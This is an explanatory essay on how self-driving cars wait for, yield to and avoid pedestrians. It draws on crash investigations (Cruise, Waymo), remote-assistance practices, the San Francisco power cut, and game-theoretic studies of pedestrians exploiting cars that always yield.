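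Researchers who combine braking and steering often make steering the fallback. One of the algorithms in *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019), a study of protection for cyclists and pedestrians, brakes moderately at first and steers only if braking can't prevent the crash. If steering can't prevent it either, the car brakes as hard as it can to reduce the impact. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey, describes another model that steers only once braking can no longer prevent a crash. The drawback is that a late swerve has to be sharper than an early one.

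Computing a swerve quickly enough is also difficult. A common method, model predictive control, repeatedly calculates the best movements for the next few moments, which can take too long in an emergency. In *Dodging the Moose*, Gharavi, Baldi and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this delay with a planner that imitates a person's sharp first turn of the wheel, which they tested on a real electric car. The obstacle in their experiments appeared suddenly but stayed still, so the car didn't have to predict its movement.

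A person who has fallen over is closer to that kind of obstacle than someone on their feet. FOX 7 Austin's *Caught on video* describes a video in which a person falls off a scooter into the road in Austin, and a driverless Waymo swerves and misses them. However, Waymo's co-CEO, Dmitri Dolgov, chose to post the video. The report also doesn't give the car's speed or distance, so it is unclear whether braking alone would have been enough.

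Dolgov also posted a video of a Waymo on a Los Angeles freeway, covered in KABC's *Waymo driverless car avoids crash on 10 Freeway in LA, video shows* (2026). An out-of-control car hit a wall and stopped in the Waymo's path, and the Waymo drove around it. Freeway speeds favour steering much more than city speeds do, and a wrecked car is unlikely to change direction.

Steering can also help before an emergency. Waymo's *Beyond the bike lane* (2021) describes a cyclist who fell while riding on the sidewalk. In a simulation of the encounter, the driving system had already moved over slightly to leave more room. Shifting half a metre within the lane takes little tyre grip and doesn't require an empty lane beside the car. It can't stop someone from jumping out on purpose, but it gives the car a little more time to brake if they do.

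## How the car waits and decides to move again

While a car is stopped for someone, its driving system keeps sensing, predicting and planning, and on every cycle the planner decides again whether to stay or move. At the ten decisions a second that Urmson described, it makes 250 of these decisions during a 25-second wait, and a single wrong one can make the car move too soon.

Even a small error rate adds up over a wait. Suppose the software has a 0.1 percent chance of wrongly judging the road clear on each cycle, and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one error in 250 cycles is then:

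1 − 0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 22 percent

The planner can avoid most of these errors by moving only after several clear readings in a row. This helps when a detection flickers on and off, but not when the sensors can't see something at all, because every reading then contains the same mistake.

### Conditions for moving

Before the car moves, the following should be true:

- The path is clear. Nothing occupies the space the car is about to enter, whether or not the software can identify it.
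- The path is likely to stay clear until the car has passed. A car accelerating gently, at 1.5 metres per second squared, takes about 3.3 seconds to travel 8 metres, which is roughly what it needs to get its whole length past a point 3 metres ahead. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers about 5 metres in that time, so the planner needs a forecast for people well to the side of the path.
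- Nobody is in a blind spot or under the car. Sensors often can't establish this on their own. The software also has to remember who was close to the car and account for anyone who has disappeared.

If a stopped car can't tell whether its path is clear, it can creep forward to get a better view. Suppose a sensor is 1.5 metres to the side of a parked van and 3 metres behind the van's front bumper. A pedestrian walking half a metre in front of the bumper stays hidden until she is 25 centimetres from stepping out past the van's side. If the sensor moves 2 metres forward, it can detect her at 75 centimetres. At walking pace, that gives the car an extra 0.3 seconds, about the same as Waymo's apparent advantage over an attentive driver in Santa Monica. Creeping is fairly safe if nobody is touching the car, because at 2 mph a car that reacts in half a second stops within about half a metre.

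Creeping also shows other people that the car plans to go, but only if the movement is easy to read. *Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026), which is mainly about cleaning robots at an airport, reviews an earlier analysis of videos of self-driving cars. Some of those cars stopped for no obvious reason, so other drivers couldn't tell whether they were yielding. A car would seem to wait, then start just as the other driver did, and both would get stuck. A slow, steady creep is probably better than repeated small starts, although the videos mostly concern other drivers, not pedestrians. A planner that never creeps may rate every path as too risky and not move at all, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

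### The minimal risk condition

Ordinary waiting ends when the road clears. If the car can't or shouldn't continue its trip, for instance because a sensor has failed or the car has hit something, the driving system tries to reach a minimal risk condition. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that SAE defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, and that, despite the name, the remaining risk need not be the lowest possible.

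Where the car stops depends on how well it can still drive. A report that Cruise (2024) commissioned after a serious crash describes how the company's cars responded to faults of different severity. With a moderate fault, a car could pull over somewhere safe. If it had lost some of its main driving functions, it slowed gradually while steering away from places such as intersections. If it had lost all of them, it stopped quickly in its lane. In each case it then shifted into park, switched on its hazard lights and stayed there until a field team collected it.

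### Asking a person

A car that is working properly but can't interpret a scene can request remote assistance. At Waymo, the driving system sends a specific question, and a remote agent answers it or gives other guidance, such as how to get past roadworks. The software then weighs the response against its sensor data and itself decides how the car moves.

The software keeps reassessing the scene while it waits for an answer from a remote agent, because the obstacle may leave. Waymo (2024) states that its cars resolve the vast majority of these situations without help. In a letter quoted by Futurism, Waymo describes the agents' answers as advice that the system "can decide to use or reject". The office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, who questioned seven companies about their remote staff in 2026, published a similar description from Aurora, which runs driverless trucks.

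Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Half work in the Philippines and half in Arizona and Michigan. The American staff include a team that deals with collisions, police and towing. Agents only advise the cars, except that some US staff can prompt a stopped car to move forward a short distance at 2 mph to get out of a traffic lane. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that they had never done so outside training.

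Koopman objects in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a car can be "in charge" of the driving while a person does some of it. The objection is fair. If a car is waiting only for an agent to answer a question, the agent largely decides whether it moves, even though the software steers.

### The Cruise crash

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were stopped side by side at a red light in downtown San Francisco. The light turned green, and both cars accelerated. A woman then entered the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against a "Do Not Walk" signal.

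The robotaxi's software predicted that the pedestrian would leave the car's lane before it reached her, and she did. But the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing in front of it. Koopman considers this inconsistent with California law, which requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down.

Oncoming traffic then forced the pedestrian to stop in the Nissan's lane. The software's forecasts for her and the Nissan implied a possible collision, but the software did not account for collisions between two other road users. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. By then the software was tracking her only intermittently. It braked a quarter of a second before impact because it detected occupied space ahead. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel ran over her. It stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact, with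 her underneath.

Accounts differ on whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent, the engineering firm that wrote the technical part of the Cruise report, concluded that the car might still have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. Koopman, citing a calculation in the same analysis, argues that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have prevented contact. She was then 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead, and the car was going 18.4 mph. Braking at 0.8 g from that speed takes 4.3 metres, so the brakes would have had to take full effect within about 0.27 seconds, which a computer might barely manage.

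The second movement was much easier to avoid. The car stood still for a twentieth of a second and then set off again, because of several errors that compounded each other:

- The software misjudged where the impact had occurred. Just before the collision, the lidar sensors it relied on could see only the woman's raised leg, and it concluded that she had hit the side of the car.
- The planned response to a frontal collision with a person was an emergency stop. For a side collision, the car pulled over to the outermost lane instead.
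- The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of the lane wrong, so the software kept trying to reach an acceptable place to stop.

The robotaxi dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. The software briefly detected her legs, which were visible to a side camera the whole time, but did not track them. The car stopped only because her body had disturbed the rotation of its wheels, which the software registered as a fault. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

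Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. One of them reported seeing the woman flung onto the hood. If the car had waited a few seconds, the staff would have had a chance to keep it where it was. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have known about the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

Koopman recommends that a car stay still after a collision until it is clear where every vulnerable person nearby is, including anyone who may be under the car. He suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to move so soon because the company had faced heavy criticism for cars that stopped and blocked traffic. The Waymo that hit the girl in Santa Monica behaved more safely in this respect, staying in its lane until a remote agent directed it to the kerb.

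California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, accusing the company of not disclosing the dragging. According to the Cruise report, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. Staff planned to show the full video without explaining it, and did not mention the dragging. Internet problems probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing the video properly. The report found no evidence of deliberate deception, but Cruise paid for the report, and its investigators did not interview the regulators.

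### A cat under the car

Shortly before midnight on 27 October 2025, a Waymo stopped to pick up passengers outside a shop on 16th Street in San Francisco. Two witnesses told Mission Local (2025) that the shop's cat, KitKat, sat in front of the car for five to eight seconds and then went underneath. Surveillance video shows him under it for about 25 seconds. A woman crouched by the front right tyre to coax him out. When she backed away, the car drove off and ran over him, killing him.

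Waymo first said that the cat had "darted" under the car as it was pulling away, which doesn't match the video. It later told The New York Times that it had left the woman out of its statement to avoid seeming to blame her (*How Kit Kat Was Killed*, 2025). The company also confirmed that its cars have no sensors underneath and that this one drove off once she was out of its path. The path was clear and likely to stay clear, but the car couldn't directly check beneath itself.

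Missy Cummings, the former NHTSA adviser, told Mission Local that self-driving cars have no memory and so lack "object permanence", the understanding that something out of sight still exists. Her claim is too broad, because driving software can keep a record of an object's movements, as Uber's did after the Tempe crash. But this car drove off as if nothing were there, and it is unclear whether its software had ever detected the cat.

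The shop's owner and the woman both suggested sensors under the car, which would help. Software could also catch some cases with existing sensors by keeping the car still and requesting assistance if something goes under it and nothing comes out. This would fail whenever the sensors missed the animal going under.

The woman's behaviour was also evidence that something might be under the car. A human driver can't see under a car either, but might have asked why she was kneeling in front of it. Matthew Wansley, a law professor who specialises in automotive technology, told The New York Times that people make this kind of inference all the time but that it sounds hard for a driving system. The woman also had no quick way to tell the car to stay. The official method was to scan a code on the outside of the car that leads to a web page with contact details.

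### A wrong answer in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

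The Waymo correctly stopped for the bus and sent an agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent mistakenly answered "No", so the Waymo drove past the bus, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't explain the mistake. Four human drivers had passed the bus illegally before the agent answered, which may have made it look as though traffic was free to go. Waymo had recalled its software over school buses a month earlier, but the recall alone would not prevent an agent from answering wrongly.

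Even a reliable agent's answer may not justify moving. Suppose the software is 90 percent sure that the signals are on, and agents answer such questions wrongly 1 percent of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are on is still:

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 8 percent

That is far too high when children may be crossing. The percentages are invented, but when the software has strong evidence of danger, it makes sense to ask a second agent or wait for the bus to leave. If the agent had wrongly answered "Yes", the car would only have lost some time.

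### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But the car sometimes sends an agent a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, then waits for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was small, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

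Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. From about 5 p.m., however, requests far exceeded their usual volume, and agents fell behind. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reports that it suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 Waymo cars operating in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96 percent of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the rest. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

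The trouble could build so quickly because requests for help pile up once they arrive faster than agents can answer them. Suppose 20 agents each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they answer 40 a minute. Cars hardly wait if 30 requests arrive each minute, but at 50 the backlog grows by 10 every minute. After half an hour, a new request has 300 ahead of it and waits seven and a half minutes for an agent. Stopped cars also block other cars, which may then need help themselves. Stanford CIS observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first.

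The stopped cars delayed emergency crews. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo stopped it. Another Waymo blocked a fire crew heading to a working fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The agency counted 42 reported incidents involving self-driving cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It acknowledges that it can't fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut, but it believes busy staff left many incidents unrecorded.

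Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That seems mostly right, because each car did what Waymo designed it to do. But the design assumed that an agent would be free to answer, and a power cut makes hundreds of cars request help at once. There had also been a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on calls to the hotline during an emergency without getting an effective response.

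Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in questions from its cars about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer questions. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, the company apologised at a city hearing in March 2026 and described more training for hotline staff and a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first. Waymo would not say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

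### When stopping is the wrong default

A stopped car can't run anyone over, but it can keep an ambulance from reaching a patient or leave its passengers vulnerable to someone obstructing the car. Cars should not stop by default in places that are dangerous or important to keep open, such as a railway crossing, a fast traffic lane or the road to a fire. If the path is clear, the car should continue to somewhere better.

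Waiting for confirmation is also the wrong default when the same cause will stop many cars together. The car needs a plan for when no answer comes, because an emergency that makes many cars ask for help may also cut their connection. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the San Francisco power cut knocked out mobile networks, and warns that an earthquake, flood or fire could leave hundreds of robotaxis frozen. If a car at a dark traffic signal has waited a minute without confirmation, it could treat the intersection as a four-way stop, or at least pull over.

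After a collision, or when someone close to the car has disappeared from view, the car should stay where it is. Moving could kill a person underneath, while a short wait usually does little harm. The decision is harder when the car has hit someone and is also blocking the ambulance. Even the 2 mph nudge that Waymo's staff have practised could badly injure a trapped person, so somebody at the scene should look under the car first. San Francisco's firefighters can already take control of a Waymo and move it by hand, but they may first have to try hand signals and then reach the company through the car's speaker, which takes them away from the emergency.

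## Whether pedestrians learn to take advantage of cars that always yield

If cars reliably stop and wait for pedestrians, people may learn that they can walk in front of them whenever they like. Adam Millard-Ball, who studied transport at the University of California, Santa Cruz, predicted this in 2016. His reasoning is sound if his assumptions hold, but evidence from the street so far gives his prediction little support, and robotaxis do not always yield.

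### The game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If neither swerves, they crash. Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, applies the game to a pedestrian and a car that want the same piece of road. He argues as follows:

- A pedestrian has far more to lose from a collision than a driver does.
- She can't be sure that a human driver will stop, because he may be distracted or drunk. She therefore usually waits, even where she has the right of way.
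- A self-driving car is never drunk or distracted, and it obeys the law. If it has room to brake, it will stop.
- Pedestrians know this, so they will cross whenever it suits them.

Crossing a street involves "an implicit, instantaneous probability calculation", in Millard-Ball's words, quoted in UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*. To make it explicit, let p be the chance that the car hits her, C the cost of a collision and T the time she loses by waiting, with both costs in seconds. She should cross if:

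p × C < T

Suppose a pedestrian can either wait 10 seconds or step out in front of a car, and she considers being hit as bad as losing a million seconds. She crosses if the chance of being hit is below 10 / 1,000,000, or 1 in 100,000. If human drivers fail to stop for 1 in 1,000 people who step out, the risk is as bad to her as losing 1,000 seconds, so she waits. If self-driving cars fail to stop for 1 in 10 million, the risk is only as bad as losing a tenth of a second, so she crosses.

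Equating a serious injury with the loss of a million seconds, or twelve days, understates the harm. If a pedestrian equated it with 100 million seconds (about three years), stepping out in front of a self-driving car to save ten seconds would be worthwhile only if the chance of serious injury were below 1 in 10 million. She can't measure such small chances herself, since even at ten cars a day she would need 27 years to step out 100,000 times. She has to rely on the cars' reputation, which one widely reported crash could change.

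The pedestrian also has to recognise which cars drive themselves. If one in every hundred cars she steps in front of has a human driver who fails to stop 1 time in 1,000, her risk of being hit is 1 in 100,000 each time she steps out, even if the self-driving cars never fail. According to an article in ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, such inconsistencies between the two kinds of car could cause more crashes while both share the road. She can also be hit by a self-driving car if she steps out too late for it to stop.

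In *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Michieli and Badia (2018) modeled an encounter between a vehicle and a cyclist at a pedestrian crossing as a formal game. They scored each outcome, with the cyclist getting 20 for riding across in front of a car that stops and −500 for being hit while riding. They then looked for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own.

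Against a human driver, the cyclist waits 94 percent of the time, even though the driver would stop 97 percent of the time. The 3 percent chance that the driver won't stop is enough to make riding no better than waiting. Against a self-driving car, the cyclist always rides and the car always stops.

The researchers then introduced a fine of 15 points for crossing out of turn and raised the cyclist's score for waiting from 3 or 5 points to 15 or 18. Together, these changes reversed the outcome, so the cyclist waited and the car went. The fine alone would not have done this, because riding in front of a car that stops would score 5 and waiting for it would score 3. Without the higher scores for waiting, the fine would have to exceed 17 points to make the cyclist wait, and the game assumes that every offender pays.

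Millard-Ball writes that a passenger's trip could be "like driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children". He also sees a possible benefit, because this could lead cities to build streets around walking. At a crosswalk where pedestrians have the right of way, "taking advantage" of a self-driving car may mean using a right that human drivers often ignore.

### The freezing robot problem

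A car that yields to everyone could get stuck in a crowd. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes a version of this called the freezing robot problem, in which a robot's surroundings become so complex that its planner classifies every path forward as unsafe.

Vague forecasts seem to be the reason a robot can't find a safe gap between pedestrians. Suppose two people stand 3 metres apart and the uncertainty about each one's position grows by half a metre per second. After 2.5 seconds, the gap that is sure to be clear has shrunk to half a metre, too narrow for most robots.

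But better forecasts don't solve the problem, as Trautman (2013) explains in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*. If a group walks towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, a planner that knows exactly where each person is heading will still find no way through. The people would probably move apart to let the robot pass, but a planner that forecasts each person separately misses this because it ignores how they will respond to the robot. In one cafeteria run, a robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

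Trautman's solution was to forecast the movements of the robot and the people together, taking into account that each might make room for the other. He tested several planners in 488 runs in a busy Caltech dining hall. At densities near one person per square metre, the cooperative planner did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the cooperative one.

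The original problem arises when a planner underestimates how much people will cooperate. Researchers who study self-driving cars also use the name for nearly the opposite problem, in which people learn that the car always yields and stop making room for it. Trautman's method doesn't solve this second problem, because a planner can count on cooperation in a friendly crowd, but the car still has to stop for someone who insists on going first.

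### Keeping a small chance of not yielding

*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) proposed a game called Sequential Chicken to model how a car and a pedestrian negotiate over who goes first. A planner can also use the game to control a car, which then keeps a small chance of not yielding.

In theory, even a tiny chance that the car won't yield is enough to make a pedestrian wait. If the car drives on with probability q when she steps out, she compares an expected loss of q × 1,000,000 seconds with the 10 seconds she would lose by waiting. The two are equal when q is 1 in 100,000, and anything higher gives her a reason to wait.

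Sequential Chicken spreads this decision over the whole approach. It divides each path into boxes and time into turns. On every turn, both players choose at the same moment whether to go slow (one box) or fast (two boxes). Going slow costs time, and if both reach the crossing point together, both pay the cost of a collision. If the car is y boxes away and the pedestrian x boxes away, the value of their position depends on the four positions they could reach next:

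v(y, x) = value of the game over v(y−1, x−1), v(y−1, x−2), v(y−2, x−1) and v(y−2, x−2)

A computer starts at the crossing point, where the costs are known, and works backwards.

The best strategy for both players is partly random. Each becomes more likely to yield as the two get closer, up to a probability of one half per turn. As soon as one slows down and the other doesn't, the contest is over and the faster one goes first.

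They collide only if they make the same choice on every turn. Suppose each yields with probabilities of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent over five turns. The chance of staying tied to the end is:

0.82 × 0.68 × 0.58 × 0.52 × 0.50 ≈ 8 percent

Every further turn at 50 percent halves the risk, so a long approach can make it very small but never zero. The model also leaves out swerving, signalling and coming to a full stop. The last omission matters most here, because self-driving cars normally deal with pedestrians by stopping completely.

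### Playing chicken at 0.2 metres per second

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, ran the first test of Sequential Chicken with human participants and a real self-driving vehicle, the one-person OpenPodcar2. They limited the vehicle's speed to 0.2 metres per second, about half a mile per hour. They also told participants to put one foot on every floor tile, so that they walked about 3.5 times slower than usual.

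Every half second, the software estimated when the vehicle and the pedestrian would reach the point where their paths crossed. If neither would be clear before the other arrived, the software played a turn of the game, and the vehicle either kept its speed or halved it. For the vehicle's strategy, the researchers treated a collision as equivalent to losing 100 seconds.

The researchers had prevented the vehicle's usual obstacle avoidance from detecting pedestrians, so an experimenter sat inside holding a handle that cut the power when released. Participants read in advance that the vehicle would vary its speed like a human driver. They also read that if the experimenter had to stop it because they were in danger, they would count as "dead" and fail the crossing.

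Twenty-seven people made 20 crossings each. Of 5,773 recorded data points, 572 involved a real conflict. The pedestrian eventually went first in 57 percent of these and the vehicle in 43 percent. In 26 percent, the pedestrian slowed down immediately. People became more likely to yield as they approached the crossing point, as the model predicts. Within the last metre they nearly always yielded, whereas the model predicts that they would yield about half the time.

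The 57 percent figure is weak evidence of who would usually win. After each crossing, the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer if the pedestrian had won and farther away after a loss. This produced many close contests, but it also pushed the results towards an even split. The data points also aren't independent, since they outnumber the 540 crossings.

The model fitted people's behaviour best when a collision counted as a loss of only 3 seconds. Taken literally, this would mean that someone who could save 10 seconds should walk into the vehicle's path even if it were certain to hit her. Soni and Fox would expect people to treat a real collision as a loss of something like millions of seconds.

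The safety limits probably explain much of the gap. A vehicle moving at 0.2 metres per second is unlikely to hurt anyone, and participants knew that a person could stop it. The model also counts being in the same box as a collision, even without contact, so the 3 seconds may partly measure the discomfort of being close to the vehicle. The experiment supports the model's general pattern, in which yielding is more likely at shorter distances, but it can't show how much risk people would accept from a car at 25 mph.

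It also can't show that a small threat makes pedestrians yield more often, because no participants faced a vehicle that always yielded. The best evidence for Millard-Ball's argument comes from the three times the experimenter had to stop the vehicle. All three participants said they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without one. They were aggressive because they trusted that something would stop the vehicle.

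### Punishing bullies with delay

In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) included a car that always gave way, but their experiment was an online game about drivers, with no pedestrians. Each participant used the arrow keys to drive towards a one-lane bridge while a virtual self-driving car approached from the other side. The car that started closer had the right of way. Participants played 20 rounds and earned 13 cents per round, minus one cent for every two seconds taken.

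In the control group, the self-driving car backed off the bridge whenever the participant drove onto it out of turn. In the experimental group, it also backed off, but in the next round it drove onto the bridge first and blocked it for about 18 seconds as punishment. If the participant then behaved fairly, the car went back to cooperating.

The researchers calculated the punishment by finding the strategy that was best for the car while keeping the human's reward low:

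maximise V_car, subject to V_human ≤ θ

Here V_car and V_human are the two players' expected rewards, assuming that the human responds in the way that maximizes their own reward, and θ is the limit on the human's reward, set at 2 cents. Without the first part of the formula, the car could punish the human by blocking the bridge indefinitely, but then it would never get across either.

About 15 percent of participants never bullied the car, leaving 16 people in the control group and 31 in the experimental group. All 16 in the control group bullied it again, compared with 17 of the 31 (55 percent) who faced punishment, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0016). One control participant called the car "completely submissive" and took advantage of it to win. Only 32 percent of the control group thought they had driven fairly, so many of them knew they were taking advantage of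 the car.

The experiment is good evidence that people will exploit a car that always yields if they gain from it and nobody can get hurt, but weaker evidence that punishment would work on a street. The participants met the same car 20 times in a row, whereas a pedestrian who has crossed a street is gone, and the next Waymo would have to recognise him to punish him. Punishing him with a delay would also hold up the passenger and the traffic behind. The car sounded its horn both when participants bullied it and when it punished them, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the delay from that of the horn.

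### What people do in the street

Ghost Driver, the Stanford study with a hidden driver, did not find pedestrians rushing to take advantage of the car, and a few were more cautious than usual. One person told Rothenbücher and colleagues about waiting to see what the car would do, starting to cross, and stopping again when it moved. Another felt that crossing had been riskier than it seemed because nobody was behind the wheel, the opposite of what Millard-Ball assumes.

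But the study was not a strong test of his prediction. The team filmed 49 of the 67 encounters at a crosswalk where pedestrians already had the right of way, so they had little to gain by being bold. The other 18 were at a traffic circle, where the researchers mainly watched cyclists. The study also recorded single encounters, and people need repeated ones to learn that a car always stops.

More recent evidence also suggests that pedestrians are cautious around self-driving cars. In *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions*, Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied close encounters between pedestrians and vehicles in Argoverse 2, a collection of 250,000 eleven-second traffic recordings from six American cities. They trained one model of how pedestrians behave around the self-driving test car that made the recordings and another for human-driven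 vehicles. In the models, pedestrians reacted sooner to the test car than to human-driven vehicles, crossed more slowly in front of it and yielded to it more often.

The large-scale comparison of yielding uses encounters that the models generated, so its accuracy depends on how well the models imitate real people. The test car also carried conspicuous sensors, which may have made people wary of it. As with Ghost Driver, the results are better evidence of people's first reactions than of how they behave after a year of living among robotaxis.

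Passengers in China describe behavior closer to what Millard-Ball predicted, although mostly from other drivers rather than pedestrians. Deng and He (2026), in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, interviewed 18 riders in October and November 2025 and took 22 rides themselves. One rider complained that the car "keeps letting others go" and recalled seeing it stand still for more than half an hour. Another said other drivers dare to cut in front of it because it won't compete for a lane. A third said it brakes hard whenever this happens.

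One passenger's robotaxi met another robotaxi at a turn, and both stood still for ten or twenty minutes, apparently each waiting for the other to move, even though nobody was taking advantage of them. This resembles Trautman's version of the freezing robot problem, because each car could have made room if its planner had predicted that the other would cooperate.

The riders were all aged 19 to 29 and described incidents from memory, so the interviews can't show how common these problems are. They do suggest that drivers may learn to exploit robotaxis before pedestrians do. Misjudging a robotaxi is more dangerous for a pedestrian, who could be killed, than for a driver cutting in, who risks a dent.

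Some people take advantage of cars that yield just for fun. In *Lads Force Waymo to Play Football*, Wilkins describes two sports influencers who lined up in front of a Waymo as if for an American football play and tried to trick it into moving early, but the car stayed still. The men were playing a prank rather than trying to cross the road faster.

### More assertive driving

By 2024, Waymo's cars were already failing to stop for some pedestrians. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) summarises a report by Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post, who filmed himself using a marked crosswalk near his home in San Francisco. Each time, he stepped onto the road, looked at an approaching Waymo and waited to see whether it would stop. In one week, more than a dozen drove past him. According to Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk*,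 the road has a 35 mph limit, and many human drivers also failed to stop. Fowler's count doesn't show how often Waymos failed to yield, because it doesn't include the cars that stopped.

Waymo told Fowler that its software predicts whether a person is about to cross or just standing around. It added that a car might not stop if the cars beside it don't yield, according to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks?*. This may be safer in some cases, because a stopped car can encourage someone to walk into the next lane, where a driver may not see her. But Fowler replied that California law requires cars to stop for people in a crosswalk. Safety researcher Philip Koopman agreed and suggested that Waymos could stop conspicuously to encourage human drivers to do the same.

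In 2025, Waymo made its cars more assertive in general. *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) quotes Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, as saying that the company wanted them to be "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary for expanding in San Francisco because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. For example, a Waymo will now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck. One man told Bindley he was startled when a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he had walked past the front of it.

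Some safety evidence supports reducing needless caution. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. When a Waymo had made a mistake, it was almost always excessive caution, such as stopping in a freeway lane. But only six of the 78 crashes involved another vehicle hitting a Waymo from behind while it was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle, so the review offers only a weak argument for yielding less to people on foot.

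The failures to yield also weaken Millard-Ball's assumption that the car will always stop. When Fowler played chicken with the cars and lost, they were probably predicting that he would wait, not threatening him. He did wait, to see what they would do. Someone who strode out without looking would give the software much stronger evidence that he was going to cross, and the car would probably brake if it had room. If so, pedestrians get to cross by being bold rather than polite, which gives them the incentive to act unpredictably that Millard-Ball described. Stopping for everyone who has stepped into a crosswalk would remove that incentive there, but would cause some delay.

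### Whether a car may threaten a pedestrian

Soni and Fox argue that human drivers already deter pedestrians from taking advantage of them by posing a small risk of collision, and that self-driving cars could do the same. But most of the risk from human drivers comes from mistakes. A driver who deliberately hit one jaywalker in 100,000 to discourage the others would be committing a serious crime, and it is hard to see why a company should be allowed to program its cars to do it.

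Suppose each of Waymo's 4,488 vehicles met ten people a day who stepped out despite the risk, and drove on in 1 of every 100,000 encounters. The fleet would hit someone about every two days, far more often than Waymo's cars injure pedestrians now. There would be fewer collisions if the threat deterred people from stepping out. But people can't perceive a risk of 1 in 100,000 by watching cars, so the company would have to advertise it or use the people it hit as a warning to others.

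The strongest objection is that a threat can deter only people who understand it. A child chasing a ball, a confused old man and the toddler who fell in a Noe Valley crosswalk would face the same risk as a prankster but couldn't respond to the threat. The car usually can't tell these people apart in the first few seconds, so it can't reserve the threat for people who might deserve it.

Discomfort could replace the risk of collision as a deterrent. Soni and Fox suggest that a vehicle could come close enough to intrude on people's personal space, a milder penalty that it could impose more often. This might be acceptable for a delivery robot at walking pace. But a small error in distance with a two-tonne car could break someone's leg, and many of the people the car frightened would have done nothing wrong.

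When a car has priority, it can still be assertive by setting off promptly and steadily, so that pedestrians see it is going, while always keeping enough room to stop if one of them steps out. People who test this bluff will discover that the car stops. They will then delay its passengers by a few seconds, which is much easier to justify than a planned collision.

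## People who block the car on purpose, and who should adapt

Anyone can delay a car that always stops for people, usually by a few seconds. But someone who stays in front of it can hold its passengers there for much longer, because the car won't drive at him and the passengers can't make it do so. This is true even if he is attacking the car, since it follows the same rule for him as for a child in the road.

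### Passengers who couldn't leave

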